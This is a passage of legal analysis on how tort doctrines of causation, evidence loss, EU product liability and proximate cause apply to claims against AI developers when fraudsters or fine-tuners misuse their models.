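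That last objection applies only if the substitute was itself the product of wrongdoing. English judges faced a similar problem with stolen property in *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002). Iraq had seized ten aircraft and given them to its state airline, which argued that Kuwait Airways would have been without them even if it had not taken them. The House of Lords rejected the argument, because otherwise everyone who handled stolen goods could escape liability by pointing to someone else who would have kept the goods from the owner. The claim was for conversion, the tort of wrongfully dealing with another's property, so a court would not have to apply the same approach to negligence.

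Wright's later work offers a compromise by separating whether the defendant caused the harm from whether it should pay if the harm would have happened anyway. Wright would excuse the defendant from paying only if the harm would have happened without anybody's wrongdoing. The developer could then rely on the chance that the fraudster would have succeeded with ordinary web search, but not on another developer's carelessness.

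This seems the best answer, and it leaves the defence little room if the clinic objects to the developer publishing the weights at all. If the rival model was equally dangerous and its developer acted reasonably in publishing it, the defendant may have acted reasonably too, in which case the clinic would lose because the defendant was not careless. If publishing the rival was careless, the substitute does not count. The defence still has some force where the two releases differed, for example if the rival came out before anybody knew that such models could forge documents. It also applies where the substitute is the defendant's own older model, provided that releasing it was reasonable.

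The compromise has two drawbacks. The court must judge the conduct of a rival model's developer, who may be abroad and may not be a party to the case. The compromise is also hard on a defendant if criminals have already built an equally good model of their own. That model is the product of wrongdoing, but no legitimate developer could have prevented it by taking more care.

### Telling the situations apart

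To find out whether the harm was overdetermined, the clinic needs the logs of every model the fraudster tried, the email, and its own records, which may show when the clerk opened each attachment. If the clerk opened the invoice at 14:22, approved the payment at 14:30 and opened the letter at 14:45, then the invoice caused the payment and the letter was an unused substitute.

An experiment can then show whether both documents mattered. Suppose an expert sends mock emails to four groups of 100 accounts clerks and counts how many clerks in each group approve the payment. The table gives two possible sets of results.

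| What the clerks receive | Payments if either document is enough | Payments if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither document | 2 | 2 |
| Invoice only | 70 | 10 |
| Letter only | 68 | 12 |
| Both documents | 72 | 70 |

In the middle column, removing the invoice lowers the number of payments only from 72 to 68, so the probability that the invoice was necessary is about 6 per cent, and the clinic would need section 27 or something like it. In the right-hand column, removing the invoice lowers the number from 70 to 12, so the probability is about 83 per cent, and the ordinary but-for test is enough against both companies. An expert who tested the email only with both documents and with neither could not tell the two patterns apart.

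Fraudsters also discard drafts, so a log may show that the second company's model wrote an invoice that the fraudster never sent. If the final invoice shares nothing with that draft, the second model is only a possible substitute. If the fraudster copied the draft's layout and fake reference numbers into the altered model's prompt, the second model contributed to the final invoice. Comparing each prompt with earlier outputs can reveal such copying.

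The best evidence of whether the fraudster could have used a different model is what the fraudster did before choosing one. Three refusals from other models that afternoon suggest that a substitute was hard to find. A working copy of another altered model on the fraudster's disk, along with forged invoices from the week before, suggests that one was readily available. A version of the substitute that could do the work must also have existed on the day of the fraud.

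In the ambulance case, the main evidence is the dispatch system's record of who sent requests, when and how many. A company whose agent started half a minute after the crash did not cause it, although it may have delayed the recovery. The engineers must also measure the load at which the system failed, because an error in that figure can change which legal test applies. If the limit was actually 9,800 requests a second instead of 6,000, removing any one company's 500 would have left 9,500 and kept the system running. Each of the twenty companies would then be a but-for cause of the crash.

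## Rules that ease proof when the evidence is missing

The ambulance service's own records could show which companies overloaded it, but the clinic may have no comparable records. If the hosting firm has deleted its log, the clinic may be able to prove that several firms were careless, but not whose model wrote the invoices or whether better safeguards would have stopped the fraud. Courts and legislatures have made exceptions for claimants in this position. Most grew out of cases of physical injury, which is again a problem for the clinic because its loss was financial.

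### Alternative liability

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot, and since neither could, it held both liable for the whole injury. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) explains that this rule, called alternative liability, requires that every defendant was careless and that everyone who could have caused the harm is in court, but that the defendants need not know more than the victim about the cause.

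An AI case could meet those conditions if there were very few candidates. Suppose card payments show that the fraudster rented the altered model from two hosting firms that week. Neither firm checked what its customers were doing, and both have deleted their logs. If the invoices must have come from one of the two, the clinic is in the same position as the injured hunter. If the fraudster might instead have run a downloaded copy on a laptop, the clinic cannot show that the invoices came from one of the two firms, and the rule does not apply.

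### Market-share liability

In *Sindell*, far more parties could have caused the harm than in *Summers*. From 1941 to 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer many years later in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Judith Sindell could not find out which of them had supplied her mother. The appeal involved only five of them, and the court refused to apply *Summers* because quite possibly none of the five had made the pills.

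The court in Sindell's case created a new rule. If the claimant sues the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. The court did not define "substantial", although the article that inspired the rule had suggested 75 to 80 per cent.

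Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Investigators recover attack scripts that an AI model wrote, but the attackers ran the model on their own machines, so no provider has a log. Other evidence shows that the scripts came from one of four open-weight models, and a jury finds that each of the four developers was careless to release its model.

The patient's family would have to argue that the models are interchangeable. All DES makers used the same formula, so every company's pills carried the same risk, and pharmacists supplied whichever brand was in stock. But language models differ in ability and in what they refuse to do. An expert could measure the difference by having each model attempt the attack many times on a copy of the hospital's network. The results below are invented.

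| Model | Share of downloads | Attempts that succeed | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 13% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 40% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled to add up to 100 per cent. Model A's developer would pay half of the damages if the court counted only downloads, but about an eighth if it also counted risk. Model D's share would rise from 5 to 27 per cent. The court in *Sindell* used sales alone, so counting risk would extend the rule. It would still serve the rule's purpose of making each company pay for roughly the harm that its own product did.

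It is also unclear what a "share" means when downloads are free. One firm's servers may fetch the same file every night, while a single download by a hosting firm may serve a million people. Users also pass copies to one another without any record. The family needs each model's share of use by attackers, which even an accurate count of all copies would not provide. The *Sindell* court faced a simpler version of this problem and counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriage. Police could estimate which models attackers prefer from cases in which they had identified the model, but those cases over-represent attackers who were careless with their records.

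Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu may ignore an American lawsuit. If the developers of models B and C did so, the remaining defendants would represent only 40 per cent of the risk. A judge might not consider that substantial, and even if the judge did, the family could collect no more than 40 per cent of its loss. The family also could not collect the share of any developer that had released its model with reasonable care.

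The family's case is much easier if the four candidates are altered copies of one base model. The family then doesn't need market shares to sue the base developer, because that developer's model was involved whichever copy the attackers used.

Lior argues that market-share liability suits AI well. A few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing, may appear only years later. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep track of what they release. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it beyond DES. They have asked whether the products were identical and whether the injury appeared long after use.

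The courts' reluctance seems justified for most AI harms. The industry is most concentrated in closed models, but their providers usually have logs, so a claimant is less likely to need the rule. Open-weight models have more developers and countless altered versions, and nobody can track the copies. Two models trained by similar methods can also differ in how dangerous they are, whereas DES products had identical formulas and were equally dangerous. Lior's argument is strongest for delayed harms, because even a closed provider will probably have deleted its logs by the time the harm appears.

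### Material increase in risk

England has a different exception. The House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) concerned three men who had breathed asbestos dust in several jobs and developed mesothelioma. Scientists could not show which employer's dust was responsible. The judges held that proof of a "material increase in risk" was enough. Lord Bingham limited this to cases in which each employer had breached its duty, nothing except asbestos at work could realistically have caused the disease, and the limits of science prevented the victim from proving more.

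Later cases and a statute settled how much each defendant must pay. In the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), one of the victims had also exposed himself to asbestos while self-employed. The judges still allowed the claim, but made each defendant liable only for its share of the total risk. Within months, Parliament reversed that limit on liability for mesothelioma only, so a victim of that disease can again recover full damages from one employer. For other diseases, each defendant still pays only its share. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld such an award for lung cancer that asbestos had caused.

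The increase in risk can be quite small. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), an employer was liable even though its dust had added only 18 per cent to the asbestos that the victim would have breathed from the general environment. Under the formula for the probability of necessity, there was about a 15 per cent chance that the harm would not have occurred without the employer's dust. Defendants still contest the threshold. In *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited*, a garage admitted that its unsafe methods had produced clouds of asbestos dust, but denied that they had materially increased the risk to the woman who died.

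One reason AI claimants would struggle to use the *Fairchild* exception is that the other possible causes must have worked in the same way. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann contrasted asbestos cases with *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), where a premature baby lost his sight after a doctor carelessly let him receive too much oxygen. The exception did not apply there because four different conditions could also have caused the blindness. Two language models that might each have written a forged invoice are perhaps alike enough to qualify, but the exception would not apply if the other possibility was that an insider stole a genuine invoice.

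The other obstacle is that the clinic's evidence is missing because somebody deleted a log, not because of a limit of science. Suppose instead that an attacker asked two carelessly designed chatbots about the same software flaw, got the same answer from both, and used it months later. Even with every log intact, no expert could establish which answer the attacker remembered. That case is closer to *Fairchild*, but the judges there stressed that their exception was narrow, and no court has had to decide whether it could cover software.

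### Paying for harms one did not cause

The main objection to these rules is that they make firms pay for harms they did not cause. Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, pointed out that a company might have to pay even if it was far more likely than not that it had nothing to do with the claimant's injury. Its right to prove its innocence was of little use, because the companies were no better able to disprove causation than the victims were to prove it. He also thought it unfair that a victim who could not identify the culprit could sue a whole industry, while one who could identify it would be compensated only if that company could pay. The burden would also fall on whichever companies a Californian court had jurisdiction over.

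In *Fairchild*, Lord Bingham defended relaxing the proof of causation. Under strict proof, he argued, an employer could escape every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people whom earlier employers had already exposed to asbestos. Careless AI developers could likewise escape liability by pointing to one another's models as possible causes of the harm.

The ordinary rule also makes firms pay for harms they did not cause. Suppose three careless developers' models together caused 100 attacks, each costing a victim $1 million, and the only evidence in any case is the share of attacks each model caused. The table shows what the developers pay, in millions of dollars, if courts accept those statistics as proof.

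| Rule | Models responsible for 60, 25 and 15 attacks | Models responsible for 40, 35 and 25 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | 100, 0 and 0 | 0, 0 and 0 |
| Proportionate shares | 60, 25 and 15 | 40, 35 and 25 |
| Joint and several liability | Any one may have to pay 100 | Any one may have to pay 100 |

Under the ordinary rules of proof, either one developer pays for 40 attacks it did not cause or none of the three pays anything. Proportionate liability matches each firm's payment to the harm it did, which is why Lord Hoffmann preferred it in *Barker*. Richardson's objection is therefore much stronger against joint liability than against proportionate liability.

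Proportionate shares only work, however, if a court can estimate them, and for open-weight models it usually cannot do so with any confidence. Their errors also average out only over many attacks. After a single catastrophe, a developer with a 40 per cent share of the risk pays 40 per cent of the loss, even though it caused either all of it or none. That is still better than letting every careless developer off, provided the claimant has first proved carelessness. Without that condition, the rule would make every developer that releases a model openly pay for crimes it could not reasonably have prevented.

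### Inferring that carelessness made the difference

Often the claimant knows whose model was involved but cannot show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) helps with this problem. Doctors at a naval hospital had mistakenly told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. Her experts could link the disease to the drug, but it was harder to show that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, caused it.

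Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that doctors limit doses because higher ones are more dangerous. If an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of harm, and that kind of harm follows, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. The defendant must then produce evidence against the inference. Ramakrishnan calls this an especially generous version of a common tendency. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), for instance, a captain did not turn back for a sailor who went overboard, and the shipowner had to pay full damages although nobody could prove that a search would have found him.

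The clinic could easily argue that refusals exist to prevent uses such as fraud, that the developer carelessly made them easy to remove, and that a fraud followed. But the inference is weak because invoice fraud is common even without AI. It was stronger for Mrs Zuchowicz because her disease was very rare and her experts had ruled out other known causes. The rule would be more useful against a developer whose model helped a beginner carry out an attack that beginners almost never manage alone. Uplift studies would still matter because they show how unusual the harm is without the model.

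Ramakrishnan notes that strong evidence of carelessness also helps in practice, because juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. According to the Restatement (Third), courts are most lenient with claimants who have gathered all the evidence they reasonably could, so the clinic has good reason to ask for every log, even those it expects to be gone.

Under a similar rule, the heeding presumption, courts assume that a person would have followed an adequate warning. The Restatement (Second) allowed a seller who gave a warning to assume that people would heed it. In *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972), about an exploding can of refrigerant, the Texas Supreme Court reasoned that claimants should benefit from the same assumption when there was no adequate warning. The manufacturer can rebut it by showing that the person would have ignored a warning. Some states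 reject the presumption, and California's appeal courts have declined to adopt it, which matters because many AI developers are based there.

The presumption could help someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, if the company knew of the fault and did not warn users. It would not help the clinic, because a fraudster has no reason to heed a warning against fraud. Chat logs may also rebut the presumption more often than ordinary evidence does, because a company with a full record could show, for example, that the user saw "check this with a doctor" six times and carried on each time.

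### When a defendant's records are gone

When a defendant has lost evidence, the claimant may ask the court to assume that it was unfavourable to that defendant. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if the defendant should have kept the records because it was facing or expecting a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot replace them. The judge may then order measures to make up for the damage to the claimant's case. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the defendant, only if the defendant intended to deprive the claimant of the evidence.

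Suppose the clinic writes to the hosting firm on 1 June, and the firm's system deletes the fraudster's prompts on 10 June because nobody switched off the 30-day limit. The deletion is careless but probably not intentional. The judge might let the jury hear about it and make the firm pay for other ways of finding the evidence. If an executive ordered the deletion after reading the letter, the jury could presume that the prompts showed what the clinic alleges. If the system deleted the prompts on 20 May, before the clinic wrote, the rule does not apply.

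A firm can also be at fault for never making a record. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman claimed that noise at work had damaged his hearing, but his employer had never measured the noise, though it should have. England's Court of Appeal held that in such a case a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The California Supreme Court had gone further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one, and nobody saw what happened. Because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, the court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths.

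*Haft* may be the most useful precedent for AI claimants. A hosting firm that rents out a model known to lack refusals, and does not monitor its customers, makes fraud easier and also fails to collect the best evidence of it. The clinic could argue that such a firm should have to prove that monitoring would not have stopped the fraudster. It could make a similar but weaker argument against a developer that published its model's weights. In *Sindell*, the court refused to apply *Haft* because the passage of time, not the companies' failure to warn, had made the DES makers impossible to identify. An open-weight developer, by contrast, has no log because of the way it released the model.

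All this depends on the record being missing because of carelessness. A jury may find a zero-retention contract reasonable because it protects customers' privacy. *Haft* also concerned a precaution that the law specifically required, while no general U.S. law requires a hosting firm to log its customers' prompts.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union has written several of these ideas into law. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while older ones stay under a 1985 directive. A model released earlier can still come under the new rules if a later update substantially modifies it.

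Only people can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The clinic could not claim because it is a business that lost money. The family of a patient who died because of a forged prescription could, but it would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer may well reply that people are not entitled to expect a general writing tool to be safe from misuse by forgers.

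The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive provides several ways to ease the burden:

- **Disclosure.** Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
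- **Breach of safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- **Typical damage.** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the family shows that what it cannot fully prove is likely.

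The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product that lacks a logging function required by law counts as breaking the safety rules. The recitals also allow a claimant to show excessive difficulty without explaining how the AI system works or why that makes causation hard to prove.

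The presumptions give the family only limited help. A defendant that withholds its logs faces a presumption of defect, but the family must still establish the causal link. "Likely" is undefined, though the recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that many European courts demand. It should therefore help in those courts, but it would add little in a country that already requires only a probability above 50 per cent. If each of the four candidate models is equally likely to have written the prescription, the presumptions don't help, because the family cannot show that any one developer's defect is a likely cause.

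The directive partly covers cases where the claimant has found a distributor but not the manufacturer. If the claimant cannot find anyone in the EU higher up the supply chain, they may ask the distributor to name its supplier, and the distributor becomes liable itself if it does not do so within a month. A hosting firm that offers other people's models might count as a distributor, which would give it a strong reason to record where each model came from.

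Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Posting software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial, but supplying it for a price, or in most cases for personal data, does. A university that publishes a model's weights is probably exempt, but a company that gives them away to strengthen its other business may not be. It is also uncertain whether weights published without the training code count as open-source. A firm that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

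Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also becomes a manufacturer. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would probably count as a substantial modification, because it raises the level of risk. The fine-tuner is not liable if the defect lay in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The original developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. If both are liable for the same damage, the family can recover full compensation from either, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the amount owed.

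Member states must bring their national laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. Claimants depend on those laws because a person cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law to match the directive as closely as they can. With a few exceptions, countries may not make the rules stricter or looser. One exception lets them keep, or for some products introduce, liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, which could matter when an AI model behaves unexpectedly.

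Courts in some countries were already using similar presumptions. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* traces the approach to *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused harm, even without scientific consensus.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if a defendant refused. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. To rely on this presumption,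 the claimant would have had to prove the fault, show that it probably influenced the output, and prove that the output led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

This proposal would have suited the clinic better than the directive that was adopted. It covered claims by businesses and left each country to decide which losses to compensate, so a clinic in a country that compensates financial loss could have used it. The clerk's evidence would have shown that the invoices led to the payment, and the presumption could have linked the developer's carelessness to the invoices. The clinic would still have had to prove whose model wrote the invoices, because the presumption covered only the output of the defendant's system.

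## Whether a user's crime or a fine-tuner's change ends the developer's responsibility

Suppose the clinic proves that the altered model wrote the invoices and that the base developer's carelessness was a but-for cause of the payment. The developer can still argue that the loss is the responsibility of the fine-tuner, who chose to remove the refusals, and the fraudster, who chose to commit a crime. Courts address this argument under proximate cause, the legal limit on a defendant's responsibility for harms it in fact caused.

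### Two tests for proximate cause

In many American states, the court asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen this kind of harm. It does not matter whether anyone could have predicted the exact chain of events or the size of the loss. England has a similar rule from a 1961 appeal, *The Wagon Mound*. A ship's crew carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and burned a wharf. The ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire, because they could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water.

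Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) instead limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot somebody, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

The two legal tests usually give the same result, because foreseeable harms are the reason for taking care. They can differ when a developer was careless about one danger and a different one led to the harm. Suppose the base developer never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, and the results would have led it to keep the weights private. Skipping that testing was a but-for cause of the clinic's loss, since the fraudster would otherwise never have had the altered model. But skipping it was careless because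 of the risk from weapons, not fraud, so section 29 protects the developer. In a state that uses the foreseeability test, the clinic could reply that any developer can foresee fraud. The clinic would do better to allege carelessness about fraud from the start.

### When a later act breaks the chain

An intervening cause is an act or event that comes after the defendant's conduct and helps cause the harm. Most intervening causes leave the defendant liable. A superseding cause is an intervening cause that ends the defendant's responsibility.

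Older courts often treated a deliberate crime as a superseding cause. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway tank car leaked gasoline into a street and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

Under Section 449 of the Restatement (Second), by contrast, another person's act, even a criminal one, does not end the defendant's responsibility if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant careless. A hotel that gives a guest's room key to a stranger does not avoid liability because the stranger was a thief. The hotel has to guard the key because of thieves, so excusing it when a theft occurs would make the duty meaningless.

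A crime that was not one of those hazards is more likely to break the chain. Under section 448, it breaks the chain unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime and that somebody might take it. The Restatement (Third) replaces these rules with the risk test in section 29. Its drafters thought that courts needed the old doctrine less now that juries can divide fault by percentage. A jury divided fault this way in 2025 after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* recounts that Tesla argued the driver should have intervened. The jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the fault but held Tesla liable for the other third.

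Section 449 favours the clinic. If the developer was careless because its model's refusals to help with fraud were too easy to remove, fraud is the harm that better refusals should have prevented. The developer would do better to argue that it owed the clinic no duty or was not careless. Judges often rule for distant suppliers on those grounds, so several well-known decisions about other people's crimes do not address proximate cause.

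### The stolen anthrax

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax, a deadly bacterium. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Florida, inhaled it and died. His widow sued the federal government and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation. She alleged that the anthrax came from a government laboratory, that samples had gone missing from an Army laboratory as early as 1992, and that both defendants had been careless about security.

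In *United States v. Stevens* (Anstead, 2008), the Florida Supreme Court held by four votes to one that a laboratory handling extraordinarily dangerous materials owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to keep others from taking and spreading them. A federal appeals court had asked it to decide the question. The laboratories had chosen to work with these materials, so the claim involved more than a failure to help a stranger. The court relied on section 302B of the Restatement (Second), under which an act can be careless because it exposes people to an unreasonable risk of someone else's crime. It cited a Florida case that allowed a British tourist to sue a car-rental company because the plates on its cars marked the occupants as targets for robbers. The dissenting judge objected to a duty owed to the whole public and would have limited it to people the laboratory should have recognised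 as likely to be hurt.

The court did not decide proximate cause, although Battelle had argued that the widow could not prove it. Anstead noted that a defendant who owes a duty can still escape liability if proximate cause is not proved. In a 2011 motion, the United States still disputed factual causation, even though the FBI had by then concluded that one of the Army's scientists sent the letters. The government settled for $2.5 million later that year, before trial.

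*Stevens* would be most useful against a developer that carelessly let somebody steal the weights of a dangerous model, but it helps the clinic less. In *Herndon v. Shands Teaching Hospital and Clinics, Inc.*, a Florida appeals court applied *Stevens* to hospital drugs that a criminal had used to harm someone. One judge disagreed, because anthrax can kill anyone who comes into contact with it, while the drugs were harmless until somebody injected them. A language model is more like the drugs, since its output usually harms nobody until a person or another program acts on it. If the majority was right, the need for that further act does not defeat a claim.

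### What the Supreme Court decided about platforms and guns

AI developers can cite two unanimous decisions in which the US Supreme Court ruled for distant suppliers. The Court decided both on aiding-and-abetting grounds and did not rule on proximate cause in either.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a victim of an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because ISIS had used their platforms. The family claimed that the companies had aided and abetted the attack under the Antiterrorism Act by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the particular wrong. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court worried that a broader rule could make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse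 of what they sell. The platforms' algorithms had treated ISIS content like any other content, and the companies' failure to remove it was too passive to count as aiding and abetting.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven gun manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to people buying for drug cartels. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against the gun industry over crimes committed with its products, except when a company knowingly breaks a law on gun sales and the violation is a proximate cause of the harm. The Supreme Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. Mexico had not identified the dealers or any specific illegal sale, or given reason to think that the manufacturers paid attention to individual dealers two levels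 down the supply chain.

A federal appeals court held that Mexico's allegations satisfied proximate cause. The Supreme Court did not decide that question, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* explains. The appeals court's view therefore offers some support to claimants who sue a company several steps away from a crime, but it has little weight because the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

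Neither Supreme Court decision defeats the clinic's claim, because negligence doesn't require proof that the developer knowingly took part in a crime. Their reasoning could still influence a judge deciding whether the developer owed a duty. *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) is closer to the clinic's case because it was a negligence case. New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because so many others stood between the manufacturers and the victims.

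The developer of an open-weight model can make the same argument, since it never dealt with the fraudster. The closed chatbot's company, however, handled all of the fraudster's requests. If the company had flagged the account for fraud and kept serving it, the clinic could allege the kind of specific knowledge that was missing from Mexico's complaint.

### The user who misuses a model

The Restatement (Third) advises judges to consider public policy before they let juries decide claims about ordinary business that somebody might abuse. Ramakrishnan quotes its example of car dealers, who have no duty to find out whether their customers have driving licences. He imagines one model that teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner learns to hack and steals cryptocurrency, and another that speeds up email and so lets a criminal spread far more malware. He does not think that releasing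 either model should be enough to make its developer liable. But he also calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse they could foresee. The AI researcher Andrew Ng comes close to that position, arguing that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the base models behind them.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares the AI developer with a knife maker. The maker presumably knows that some people will use its knives to hurt others, but it is generally not liable, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce would apply the same reasoning to AI unless the system is obviously dangerous and lacks suitable safeguards, or the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have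 to be for either exception to apply.

The exception for dangerous systems draws on an older idea in English law. People usually have no duty to stop strangers from doing wrong, but in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987) Lord Goff recognised an exception for someone who creates a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), for instance, a driver left horses unattended in a busy street and a boy threw a stone at them. They bolted and injured a policeman who tried to stop them, and the driver's employer was liable. The Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer would be liable on this basis if it knew its model could do certain kinds of harm when misused and the model lacked suitable safeguards. It expects such cases to be rare.

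A&O Shearman replies that the comparison with knives may be weaker than the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of a model could do far more serious and widespread harm. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a ship was sold for scrap, likely to end up in Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards, and a worker died dismantling it. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that a company involved in the sale had created a source of danger, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

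The scale of possible harm is a good reason to demand more care from developers, but it is less clear why it should affect the chain of causation. A murderer who uses a model to make a poison has chosen to kill just as freely as one who uses a knife. A more relevant difference between the model and the knife is the developer's control over later use. A knife maker cannot stop a particular stabbing, while the provider of a closed model receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. The Taskforce's exception for preventable misuse therefore suits closed models best. A developer that publishes weights gives up that control, so a court would have to look mainly at whether publishing them was careless, which depends heavily on the scale of possible harm.

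An American court may soon have to decide whether a user's crime ends the developer's responsibility, since the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting raises that question directly.

### The fine-tuner who alters a model

Courts have long dealt with buyers who disable a product's safety features. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable. The court later softened this position in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), holding that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. New Jersey's courts have given more weight to whether the manufacturer could foresee the alteration.

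The base developer would compare its model's refusals to the safety gate, and in New York it might defeat a product liability claim with that comparison. In a state where liability depends on foreseeability, it would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the fine-tuner's changes. Williams and colleagues report that further training can remove a model's safeguards fairly cheaply and leave most of its abilities intact.

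The main argument for shifting responsibility to the fine-tuner is that it controls the change, choosing the data and the purpose, while the base developer cannot predict everything that thousands of other people will do to its model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that supplies its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them into a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. If the developer had no reason to expect carelessness, he doubts that any court would hold it liable, and he thinks liability would discourage developers from sharing useful models.

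Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, proposes treating fine-tuning as a separate source of liability. Zhang objects that existing rules treat it as an ordinary use of a model, although it changes what the model can do and how dangerous it is. Under Zhang's proposal, fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the process and be separately liable for their data. Courts would use an objective standard to judge whether fine-tuners should have foreseen the model's new abilities. Fine-tuners would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

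The argument for keeping the base developer responsible is partly practical. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be altered versions of existing ones. Some fine-tuners are anonymous and many have little money, while base developers are few and usually well funded. Fine-tuners may also weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it, as happened in research Williams and colleagues cite, where the training data was harmless and commonly used. The base developer is more likely than a small firm to know about that weakness, so its responsibility should arguably be greater when the fine-tuner was innocent.

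A malicious fine-tuner deserves more blame than the developer, but that need not excuse the developer. Making fine-tuners separately liable would give the clinic another defendant without releasing the developer. Section 449 applies to a fine-tuner's deliberate wrong as it does to a fraudster's. It seems fairest to keep a developer responsible for changes it should have foreseen and let the jury assign a malicious fine-tuner a larger percentage of the fault.

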